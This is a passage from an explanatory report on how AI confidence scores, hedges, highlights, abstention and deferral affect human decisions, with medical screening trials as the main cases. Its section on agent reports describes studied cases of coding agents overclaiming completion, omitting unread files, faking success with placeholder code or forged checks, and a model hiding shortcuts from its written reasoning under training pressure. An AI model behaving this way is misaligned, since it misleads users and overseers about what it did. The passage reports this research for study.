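Only the first-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no hedges. This is weak evidence that first-person wording is better, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups. The gap in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers was also larger in the impersonal group. Participants in that group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system as a whole, including its unhedged answers. Participants who saw this wording were also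 less willing to use the system in future.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges could still help because the AI was right only half the time, while participants without it were right 74% of the time. Anything that made people trust the AI less would have improved their results. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

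In the puzzle study, the effect of hedges depended heavily on where they appeared. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 participants to judge recorded moves by the AI without seeing the board. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right from wrong. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to messages about moves they knew to be wrong. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. A real system can't identify its wrong moves in advance, so the researchers also placed hedges according to the model's stated doubt, which distinguished wrong moves from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Participants deferred to these hedges too, but made no better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do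 more harm than good.

### Marking the doubtful words

A system can highlight the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong instead of hedging the whole answer. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three pieces of AI-written code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

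Low-probability highlights did not help. They often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, because the model had spread its probability over the many names a programmer could choose. Programmers took an average of 9.6 minutes with these highlights, 9.3 with none and 8.6 with the highlights that predicted edits. They were significantly faster with the predicted edits than with the low-probability highlights, but only marginally faster than with no highlights. Their finished code passed 30%, 38% and 50% of the tests respectively, but with so few participants these differences were not statistically significant.

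The edit predictions were also unusually good, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked other programmers to fix the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. A commercial product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even these highlights missed a bug in one task. They marked a single stray character, and deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed on one special case that the tests did not cover.

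### Citations and links

Readers of a legal memo take a cited court case as a sign that the memo is reliable, but a language model can produce a citation whether or not the case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief with invented cases. An invented citation can include plausible parties, a court and a year, so a reader cannot tell from the text that it is invented. Such rulings show that lawyers miss invented citations, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because judges never see the ones that colleagues catch.

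A reader can look up a case to confirm that it exists and read it to see whether it supports the argument. A link makes both quicker, but many answers refer to authority without one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between chatbots and ordinary users. Among replies that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The second figure may be too low, because saved conversations can lose links that were shown on the original screen. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Biswas and Lin could not see whether the other users checked elsewhere.

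People may not open links even when they are provided. In the hedging experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the AI's answers but reported having read the linked sources for around two thirds. One explained that seeing a link title that agreed with the AI's answer was enough to settle the question. Such a reader is reassured by the link without using it to check the answer. Lawyers have professional reasons to be more careful, but they could take the same shortcut.

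### What an agent's report should contain

An agent may run hundreds of commands during a task, and the person who assigned it rarely reads them all. That person therefore learns of failures mainly from the final report. To be useful, the report has to state which steps the agent skipped, which tests it did not run and what it assumed.

Suppose an agent searches a company's 412 contracts for clauses that let the other side cancel after a takeover. A report that it found none is dangerous if 24 of the contracts were scans it could not read. A usable report would list those 24 files and state that the agent searched only the English versions and assumed that the latest amendment in each folder was in force. A lawyer reading it would then know what to check by hand.

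*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for software. It recommends that every claim of success name the version it concerns, the test conditions, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. In one of the paper's cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

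Of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In 69% of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes when it had also made genuine edits and passed tests. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve a disputed report. The sessions came from developers who work in public and had agreed to share their logs, so the rates inside companies may differ.

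### How often agents leave out failures

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured omissions that anyone could verify from the agent's log. They gave 12 models five sets of files to review, including a security audit and a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although each set was small enough for the model to process at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line of it.

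Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% described the review as complete, 27.5% did not mention the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. The share that misled the reader, by false claim or omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the work to subagents, the reviews covered more files, but between 83% and 100% of those that remained incomplete still did not disclose the gap.

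Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task, because graders often see the report and not the work. They deliberately made the reviews laborious because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates apply to demanding work.

In other cases the report omits a failure because the agent never found it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long programming projects with a time limit of two to four hours per step, and checked each step with tests mostly hidden from the agent. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26% it named specific failures, and in 19% it left no final report.

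A report without reservations was therefore weak evidence of success. Of the steps with such a report, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. The difference varied by model. For Claude Opus 5.5, 43% of all steps failed, compared with 26% of those reported without reservations. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%. A claim of completion is thus stronger evidence from some models than from others, and users can learn this only from measurements like these.

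An agent's own tests often miss its mistakes because they rest on the same misreading of the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents missed a requirement in 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. In *FeatureArc* (2026), work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had succeeded and 47.9% when it had failed. A report that all tests passed is useful only if it includes who wrote the tests and what they covered. Zeng and colleagues observed that successful runs tended to use an independent check, such as a comparison with the original program.

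Programming suits agents relatively well because running the software often reveals errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that programming agents failed to notice their mistakes when reasoning in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failed test or an error message caught the mistake. Some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check could catch this. Legal memos and benefit decisions also have no test suite, so failure rates from programming may understate how often agents fail at such work.

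The rates also vary with the task and with the way researchers count. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small programming jobs that offered a tempting shortcut, and counted how often each combination took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most never did this in 12 runs, and two did it twice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures on a set of everyday app tasks, among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. That figure doesn't show how often the agents failed. The paper also found more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration.

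Another model can check the report, but it has to compare the report with the log. Models that judge whether an agent has succeeded tend to take a confident closing message as evidence, according to the same paper. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the log. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when they only asked it to find them, and 87% when they had it check each claim against the types of error they had catalogued. With the second method, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the false alarms were sound inferences that the log did not explicitly confirm. A checker like this could add a list of doubtful claims to the agent's report, but nobody has yet tested whether that improves readers' decisions.

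### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or a monitoring program can search this text for warning signs, such as a plan to skip a test. This works better for catching shortcuts that a model describes as it takes them than for catching the overlooked errors discussed above, because a mistake the model has not detected will not appear in its reasoning.

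Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its shortcuts depends on how the provider trains the model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A deployer cannot easily interpret a clean reasoning record without knowing whether training put pressure on the reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

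Monitors that read a model's internal activity do not depend on what it writes. *MCAIR* (2026) proposes to use a model's internal representations to detect unfaithful reports by agents. It defines a report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that a task is complete when the record of the agent's actions does not support this. Anthropic's interpretability team takes a broader approach. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely but was making progress on tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Normally, only the provider of a commercial model can run such a monitor, so a doctor or lawyer would benefit from its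 alerts only if the provider passed them on.

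## Recognising unreliable cases and handing them back

A confidence score or a hedge leaves the professional to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. A system can also use its uncertainty estimate to withhold the answer, pass the case to a person or add a second reader. This helps only if the estimate identifies the cases that the system gets wrong, and the system gives some wrong answers with very high confidence.

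### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier learns a boundary between categories but not the limits of its training data. Its confidence usually grows with distance from the boundary, so an input far from anything in the training data can get a confidence score close to 100%.

Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of diabetes from blood glucose. Its developer trained it on British patients with values between 4 and 12 millimoles per litre, and its raw score is the glucose value minus 8. A healthy patient with a value of 5 gets a raw score of −3 and an estimated risk of about 5%. An American laboratory would report the same blood sample as 90, because it measures in milligrams per decilitre. The raw score would then be 82, and the estimated risk practically 100%. Temperature scaling would not help, since halving the raw score to 41 still gives an estimate of practically 100%.

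The value of 90 is an out-of-distribution input, a case unlike the model's training data. Images can be out of distribution for less obvious reasons, such as coming from a different camera. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model for images of the digestive tract that had an AUROC of 0.994 on images like those in its training data, but only 0.723 on images acquired differently.

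### Checking the case

Input-quality tests are the simplest protection, though they only catch problems that somebody thought of in advance. A program checks that each value lies in a plausible range, no required field is empty, and an image is sharp and shows the right part of the body. A rule against glucose values above 50 would have caught the wrong unit.

A distance check compares the new case with the training data as a whole. If glucose in the training data averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 90 is more than 41 standard deviations away. For several measurements at once, developers often use the Mahalanobis distance *d*:

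*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the new case, *μ* is the average training case and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are each unremarkable in an adult, but the combination is rare, so its distance is large. For images, developers usually compute the distance using the activity in one of the network's last layers, because distances between raw pixels mostly reflect brightness and position.

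The developer might flag every case that lies further from the training data than 99% of held-out cases, which would also flag about 1% of ordinary patients. Distance measures how unfamiliar a case is, not how likely the model is to be wrong. Images from a new scanner may lie far from the training data even though the model reads them correctly, and a rare tumour may produce much the same activity in the network as a harmless lump.

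Developers can also check whether several models disagree about the case. The endoscopy study compared an ensemble with a single model's confidence for choosing which images to withhold. When the resolution of the images had changed, accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over different shares withheld, was 78.6% with the ensemble and 77.9% with the single model. This gain is small given the extra computation needed to run several models.

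### Monitoring for drift

Checks on single cases can miss a gradual change in which no patient looks unusual. Drift is a change over time in the cases, or in their relation to outcomes, that makes a deployed model less accurate. A hospital can look for drift by comparing this month's inputs and scores with those from a reference period. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a prospective trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, in which the researchers found a shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. The system did not influence patients' care during the trial run, so the researchers found the problem before it could do harm.

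The smaller the clinic, the longer such a change takes to become visible. Suppose a tool should give its top score to 10% of scans but gives it to 7.2%. Across 50,000 scans, chance can't explain the difference. But a clinic with 200 scans a month would see about 14 top scores instead of 20, which is within normal monthly variation.

Changed scores also don't show whether the model has become less accurate. To find that out, the hospital needs true outcomes, which arrive late in breast screening. Cancers that a screening round missed may take two years to appear, and the Swedish screening trial described below enrolled its last women in December 2022 but published its results on missed cancers in January 2026. In other work, an official who refuses a benefit claim because of a risk score may never learn that the claim was sound. A correct warning can even look like a false one when treatment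 prevents the event that the model predicted.

Comparing new inputs and scores with earlier ones cannot reveal a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a new drug halves the death rate among patients with certain blood values, those values and the model's scores look the same as before, but the predicted risks are now too high.

When outcome data are incomplete, a hospital can use a random audit, in which experts review a sample of cases without seeing the model's output. The sample has to include cases on which the model was confident, because nobody would otherwise look for errors there. If the experts find no errors in 500 of these cases, the hospital can be 95% sure that the error rate for confident cases is below about 0.6%. How often staff override the model is easier to measure but harder to interpret, since a fall may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped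 checking its output.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Abstention means that the model gives no answer for a case. Usually the developer sets a threshold, and the system withholds every answer with a lower confidence score. The idea is old, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow. Evaluators describe the result with two numbers, for which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives formal definitions. When every error counts equally, they are:

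coverage = answered cases ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answered cases

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible coverage. If the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the risk falls as the model answers fewer cases. If they are no better than chance, the curve is flat. A smaller area under the curve is better.

In *ReCAP* (2026), abstention cut the error rate of models that identify visual features in medical images from 23.3% to 9.6% on one dataset and from 8.2% to 2.7% on another. An error rate after abstention should always be reported with the coverage, the share of cases the model answers, because a model that answers only the easiest case in a thousand could have an error rate of zero. *DEGRE* improves the choice of which cases to hand back by training a small network to predict errors from an ensemble's average confidence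 and its disagreement. Across twelve medical imaging benchmarks, this reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68% compared with a standard ensemble.

Developers can set the threshold in several ways. *AbstainGNN* (2026) distinguishes methods that assign a penalty to each withheld answer from methods that fix the coverage, meaning the share of cases the model answers. Under the first approach, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a withheld one. At 85% confidence, answering carries an expected penalty of 0.15, so the model should answer. At 75% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.25, so the model should abstain. This calculation is correct only if the confidence scores are calibrated. Developers can also start from a target accuracy. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* does this for American cancer registries,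 which extract details of tumours from pathology reports. Its method withholds as few reports as possible while meeting the target.

A system that abstains can still report a partial result. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) proposes a system for defects on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. The system diagnoses clear cases automatically, returns both candidates when it cannot distinguish between two defects that look alike, and escalates the remaining cases to a person. An engineer who receives two candidates has much less to rule out than one who is told only that the case is uncertain.

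### When handing back reduces errors

Suppose a hospital's AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. It hands back the 200 cases on which it is least confident, and these contain 60 of the errors. The system keeps 800 cases with 40 errors, so its selective risk (the error rate on the cases it keeps) is 5% instead of 10%. The hospital's total number of errors also depends on how well staff handle the other 200. If they get 80% of them right, they make 40 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 80. At 70%, they make 60 errors and the total is still 100.

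In general, if the system makes *E* errors in all and hands back *R* cases containing *e* of them, and people are right on a share *h* of those cases, the new total is *E* − *e* + *R*(1 − *h*). This is an improvement only if

*h* > 1 − *e* ÷ *R*

The right-hand side is the model's accuracy on the cases it returns, which is 70% here. Abstention therefore reduces errors only if people do better than the model on those cases. Their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide, because a blurred scan, for example, is hard for a radiologist too. A radiologist who is right on 95% of all scans may be right on only 65% of the returned ones, and abstention would then add errors.

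The same condition applies to every additional batch of cases. The table extends the example to other thresholds, using invented numbers for how the errors are spread.

| Cases handed back | AI errors among them | Selective risk | Total errors if people are 80% right | Total errors if people are 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 38 | 6.9% | 82 | 92 |
| 200 | 60 | 5.0% | 80 | 100 |
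| 400 | 84 | 2.7% | 96 | 136 |

Selective risk improves all the way down the table, but total errors do not. In the last step, the system hands back another 200 cases, of which it would have got 176 right. People who are 80% right get only 160 of them right. For people who are 70% right, the best of these options is to take back only 100 cases. Even the step from 100 to 200 cases is of doubtful value for the better group, since it takes 100 extra readings to prevent two errors. A provider that advertises only the selective risk could thus make the worst option in the table look like the best. (The table also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.)

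### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of the person who receives the case. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely that person is to be right. The developer trains the system on past cases for which both the true outcome and the person's own decision are known, and the system passes on a case when

P(person right) − P(model right) > cost of the person's time

The penalty for each extra reading has to be on the same scale as the penalty for an error. A penalty of 0.05, for example, means that a hospital would accept 20 extra readings to prevent one error.

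Suppose the model is 65% confident about each of two chest X-rays. One is blurred, and radiologists are right on 55% of such images. The other shows traces of an old operation, and radiologists are right on 95% of those. A 70% confidence threshold would hand back both, whereas learning to defer would hand back only the second. Learning to defer could also hand back a case on which the model is 85% confident if radiologists are right on 97% of similar cases.

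The main difficulty is that hospitals rarely have thousands of cases that their radiologists read without AI and whose outcomes are known. An estimate for the average radiologist may be wrong for the one on duty, and an estimate for each individual needs far more readings and becomes outdated when staff leave. People may also perform differently once the system sends them only hard cases. Keeping the case is also a poor answer for the blurred X-ray, since the hospital could take another image.

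### Abstention on chest X-rays

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a study in *Scientific Reports* of a model that checks chest X-rays for four findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The model withholds its answer on a finding when the predicted probability is too close to 50%. On NIH ChestX-ray14, a large American image collection, it withheld 30% of its answers. On the rest, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 7 to 9 percentage points.

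*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an early version of the study and had mixed results. It used the same type of network and the same criterion for withholding answers. On the NIH images, the AUROC fell for three of the four findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it dropped from 0.73 to 0.68 even though the model withheld 43% of its answers. On another collection, MIMIC-CXR, the model withheld at most about 3% and the AUROC rose by half a point at most. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the drop on the NIH images to a difference between datasets, one of the situations where a hospital would most want abstention to work.

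ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), a June 2026 revision, reports gains of 4 to 9 points in balanced accuracy on 11,212 NIH images, and a benefit when the researchers left a whole dataset out of training. These later results are more encouraging, but they use a different measure. Balanced accuracy depends on yes-or-no decisions, so it tends to improve when the model skips the cases nearest the cut-off, whereas AUROC measures how well the model ranks all the remaining patients.

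The improvement in balanced accuracy applies only to the answers the model gave, so it does not show whether a hospital would make fewer errors overall. The saving in work may also be smaller than a coverage of 70% suggests. With four findings per image, the withheld 30% of answers could all fall on the same 30% of images, but if they fell independently, 76% of images would have at least one withheld answer, and a radiologist would have to look at all of those. The problem is worse for systems that outline tumours or organs, because they can abstain on single pixels. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* warns that this produces fragmented maps that may be impractical for a person to review.

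### Two breast-screening programmes

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which gives AI a natural role in deciding where human attention goes. The largest study of this kind is PRAIM, from Germany's national programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose scans 119 radiologists read. The AI tool, made by the company Vara, which also contributed authors to the paper, used two thresholds:

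- Normal triage: the tool tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. These made up 59% of scans in the AI group. Radiologists still read them.
- Safety net: for the most suspicious 1.5%, the tool at first showed nothing. If the radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious, a prompt appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the judgement or keep it.

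The remaining 39% of scans got neither a tag nor a prompt. In effect, the tool abstained on them.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans crossed the safety-net threshold. The prompt appeared for 2,233 of these, and radiologists changed their judgement on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 prompts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second reader also checked every scan and might have caught some of them. The researchers could not yet tell how many cancers were among the 1,156 scans for which radiologists rejected the prompt.

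Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal". The true number may be higher, because the radiologists knew about the tag and read these scans quickly, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for untagged scans. The researchers acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias to reduce false alarms.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same. The unadjusted detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the others. That left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.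 They also tested their method on a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, so the test can't exclude a sizeable remaining bias.

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, a tool called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, yet radiologists found 338 cancers there, compared with 262 in the other group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

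Finding more cancers at screening clearly helps only if some of them would have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is the strongest evidence so far that a risk score can safely decide how many people check a case.

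The trial does not show which part of the procedure helped. Radiologists saw the risk score while reading and could switch on marks over suspicious areas after a first look. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making readers more alert on high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Readers still used their own judgement. They were told to recall women with the highest scores, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but recalled only 39% of them. The result is compatible with Taib and colleagues' finding that readers miss more cancers when the tool misses them. Cancers that the tool misses are rarer in ordinary screening, and the additional cancers found with AI can outweigh them.

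Other programmes hide the AI's risk score from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans above a set risk score went to a meeting of radiologists even if both readers had cleared them, so the AI could add cases for review without making the first readers less attentive.

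A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial's exact results no longer apply to the product, so a hospital should check after each update how many scans the rule sends to a second reader.

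### Uneven abstention and silence

Abstention can fail for rare diseases even when it works on average. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The best standard model had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered every case. When it withheld its uncertain answers, its AUROC averaged 0.705 across thresholds, so it performed worse on the cases it still answered.

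Rare conditions were the main problem. If only 5% of patients have a condition, the model may estimate the risk at 40% for the patients it ranks highest and 2% for most others. A rule based on uncertainty treats 40% as doubtful and 2% as confident. It therefore withholds predictions for the patients with the strongest signs of disease and keeps a large group of confident negative predictions, including those for patients whose condition the model has missed.

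Lechuga López and colleagues blame overconfidence on rare conditions. The calibration error averaged 49 percentage points among patients who had a given condition, compared with 2 among all patients. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because any model that rightly gives most people a low risk will look overconfident about the few who turn out to be ill. The drop in AUROC is more convincing evidence of a problem. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the calibration error for patients who had them, but did not reliably improve abstention.

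The study compared conditions, but the same thing can happen with groups of patients. Suppose a model was trained on data from few patients from an ethnic minority. If its uncertainty estimates work, it might hand back 40% of their cases and 15% of everyone else's, and minority patients would wait longer for a result. If it is overconfident about them, it might hand back 15% of both groups' cases and leave more uncorrected errors in the minority group. The equal rates would look fair but be worse for those patients. A hospital therefore needs to know, for each group, both the share of cases handed back and the error rate among the rest.

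Users also draw conclusions when a system gives no output. In an Australian study, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, the AI tool could not score 296 of 7,829 mammograms for technical reasons. Screening found cancer in three of the women without a score, and two more had cancers that appeared later. Screening found cancer at a similar rate, about 1%, in women with and without a score. A missing score therefore did not mean that a woman was healthy, but a reader used to seeing marks on suspicious scans could easily assume it did.

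The German safety net can mislead radiologists in a similar way. For most scans without a "normal" tag, the tool had reached no confident conclusion, but a radiologist who passes such a scan and gets no prompt may think the AI agrees. In the Swedish trial, the tool failed to score 368 scans, and scans that the AI had not processed went to two radiologists without AI, as in ordinary screening. That is a sensible default because it leads to more human checking when the software fails.

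## When a confidence score improves a decision

In the Swedish screening trial, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read a scan. More often, a single professional sees an answer with a confidence score beside it and decides whether to accept the answer. The score can improve that decision only if it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. How much it helps also depends on how often the professional would have been right alone.

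### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or AUC for short. For confidence scores, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Medical papers usually report the AUC for ranking patients by risk, rather than the AUC for how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A good value for the first does not guarantee a good value for the second, so a hospital has to ask for both.

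Discrimination is also separate from calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person's discrimination is perfect, but their confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. A user who knew the pattern could reject every error, but one who took the 99% at face value would accept them all.

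### The switch point

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much an ideal user could gain from a confidence score. Suppose a person is right with probability *c* on every case and knows it. The AI's answers are more likely to be right when its confidence is higher, and at some score, the switch point, the AI is as reliable as the person. Below that score the person should keep their own answer, and above it they should follow the AI. If the scores are calibrated, the switch point equals *c*, so a person who is right 70% of the time should follow the AI when its score is above 70%. If the AI is overconfident, the switch point is higher than *c*.

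The share of right decisions is then

combined accuracy = *c* × [*θ* Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*) Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

with *r* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*) ÷ *d* − *d* ÷ 2

- *θ* is the AI's accuracy over all cases.
- *d* is its discrimination, the distance between its average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. The unit is the standard deviation, and confidence is on a log-odds scale. The AUC equals Φ(*d* ÷ √2), so an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a *d* of 1.81.
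- logit *x* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)).
- Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.
- *r* is the position of the switch point relative to the AI's average confidence on right answers. Φ(*r*) is therefore the share of its right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

The part of the formula that begins with *c* covers cases where the person keeps their own answer. The rest covers cases where the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The formula assumes that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, of equal width, for wrong answers.

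Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and uses an AI that is right 75% of the time, with a confidence score that separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. About 111 of the right answers and 195 of the wrong ones fall below the switch point, the score below which the person keeps their own answer. The person gets 214 of these 306 cases right. They follow the AI in the other 694 cases, and 639 of those answers are right. Together they make 853 right decisions, or 85.3%, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

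Now give the same person an AI with an accuracy of 80% but an AUC of only 0.60. Its answers fall below the switch point in about 55 of 1,000 cases, and the combined accuracy is 80.2%, almost the same as for the AI alone. This AI would need an AUC of about 0.84 to match the less accurate one. The comparison depends on the user, though, as the formula shows for three levels of skill:

| Person's accuracy alone | With AI 75% accurate, AUC 0.90 | With AI 80% accurate, AUC 0.60 |
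|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 85.3% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 90.0% |

People who know little about a task are better off with a more accurate AI, because they should follow it nearly every time. Skilled people gain more from an AI whose confidence scores reliably separate its correct answers from its errors, because they can then use their own judgment where the AI is likely to be wrong. If the scores separate the two with an AUC of only 0.60, the person and the AI together are hardly more accurate than the better of them alone.

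### The test with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 online participants in the United States. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots and had to identify the most common of four colours. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The correct colour appeared after every trial. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five simulated AIs. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

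| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Better discrimination improved decisions even when the AI's accuracy stayed at 66%. The AI that was right only 55% of the time led to significantly better decisions than the 66% accurate AIs with an AUC of 0.89 or less. Participants came close to the formula's predictions, even though they had to work out what the scores meant as they went along.

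An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models on factual questions. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.876 for one model, but the model made so few errors that the estimate is imprecise. The groups with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.89 therefore best indicate what a buyer can expect, and their results differed by only four points.

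### When calibrated scores mislead

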